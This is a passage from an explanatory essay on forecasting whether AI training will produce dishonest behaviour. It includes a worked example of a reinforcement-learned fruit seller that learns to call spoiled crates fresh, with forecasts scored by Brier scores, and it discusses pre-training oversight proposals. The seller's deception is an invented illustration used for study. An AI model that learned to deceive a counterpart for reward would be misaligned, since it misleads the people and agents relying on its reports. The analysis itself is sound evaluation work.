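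The number of environments matters more than the number of runs, because ten agents trained in the same game are likely to learn similar habits. With 50 environments where lying is rewarded, an estimated false-alarm rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The questions in *Alignment Forecasting* are closer to such a sample than the case histories are, because they cover harmless datasets and every case in which nothing emerged. But the researchers wrote many of the harmful datasets to produce misbehaviour, so the 22% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

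### A written forecast for a trading game

An invented game shows what a forecast could look like. A seller and a buyer trade fruit for 20 rounds. In each round the seller has one crate, equally likely to be fresh or spoiled, and only the seller can see its condition. The seller sends a free message, "fresh" or "spoiled", and the buyer then buys the crate for 4 points or refuses it. A fresh crate is worth 6 points to the buyer and a spoiled one is worth nothing. After buying, the buyer learns whether the crate was fresh. Both agents start with random behaviour and learn together by reinforcement, each rewarded only for its own points.

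The forecaster first works out when a lie would gain the seller more points than it loses. Suppose the buyer trusts the seller until it catches a lie, then never buys again. In the last round, calling a spoiled crate fresh earns the seller 4 points, with no later points to lose. In the round before, the lie earns 4 but loses the 4 that the seller could expect from the last round, so it breaks even. In the third-last round, it earns 4 but loses an expected 6. The forecaster therefore expects lies mainly at the end, and writes four predictions to check on 1,000 games after training.

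Now suppose the trained seller calls 35% of spoiled crates fresh, about equally often in every round, and never calls a fresh crate spoiled.

| What the statement covers | Statement | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | The seller calls at least 1% of spoiled crates fresh. | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Kind | The seller calls at least 1% of fresh crates spoiled. | 0.1 | False | 0.01 |
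| Rate | The seller calls more than 20% of spoiled crates fresh. | 0.3 | True | 0.49 |
| Occasion | The seller lies about spoiled crates at least twice as often in the last round as in the first ten. | 0.9 | False | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time. The forecaster predicted the kind of dishonesty well but was wrong about its rate and badly wrong about its occasion. The average hides this difference, so the three scores are more informative separately.

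The forecaster wrongly assumed that the buyer would learn to punish lies, but the buyer could profit without doing so. If the seller labels all fresh crates and 35% of spoiled ones as fresh, a crate labeled fresh is fresh about 74% of the time. It is worth 4.44 points on average and costs 4 points. A few short pilot runs might have shown that the buyer kept buying after a lie, and the forecaster could then have changed the last two probabilities before the main run.

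One game is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even good forecasts sometimes fail. To show skill, the same person would need to forecast many games and score better than simple rules, such as always predicting that new agents will lie as often as earlier ones did.

### Requirements before training

A forecast like this must be made before training starts, but much of the testing of AI systems happens between training and release. For example, the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe requires a finished model, and the results can inform OpenAI's decision about whether to release that model.

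Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this requirement can apply before training ends. The notice concerns the model's scale, and the article does not require a forecast of how the model will behave.

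Chen, Lee and colleagues cite two proposals from 2026. In July, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, called for outside organisations to assess training runs. *Plan A* proposed that developers publish their training data but not the finished models' weights. Published data would let outsiders forecast the results of imitation training. To forecast the behaviour of a game-playing agent that learns from its own score, they would also need the reward, the rules and a description of the opponents.
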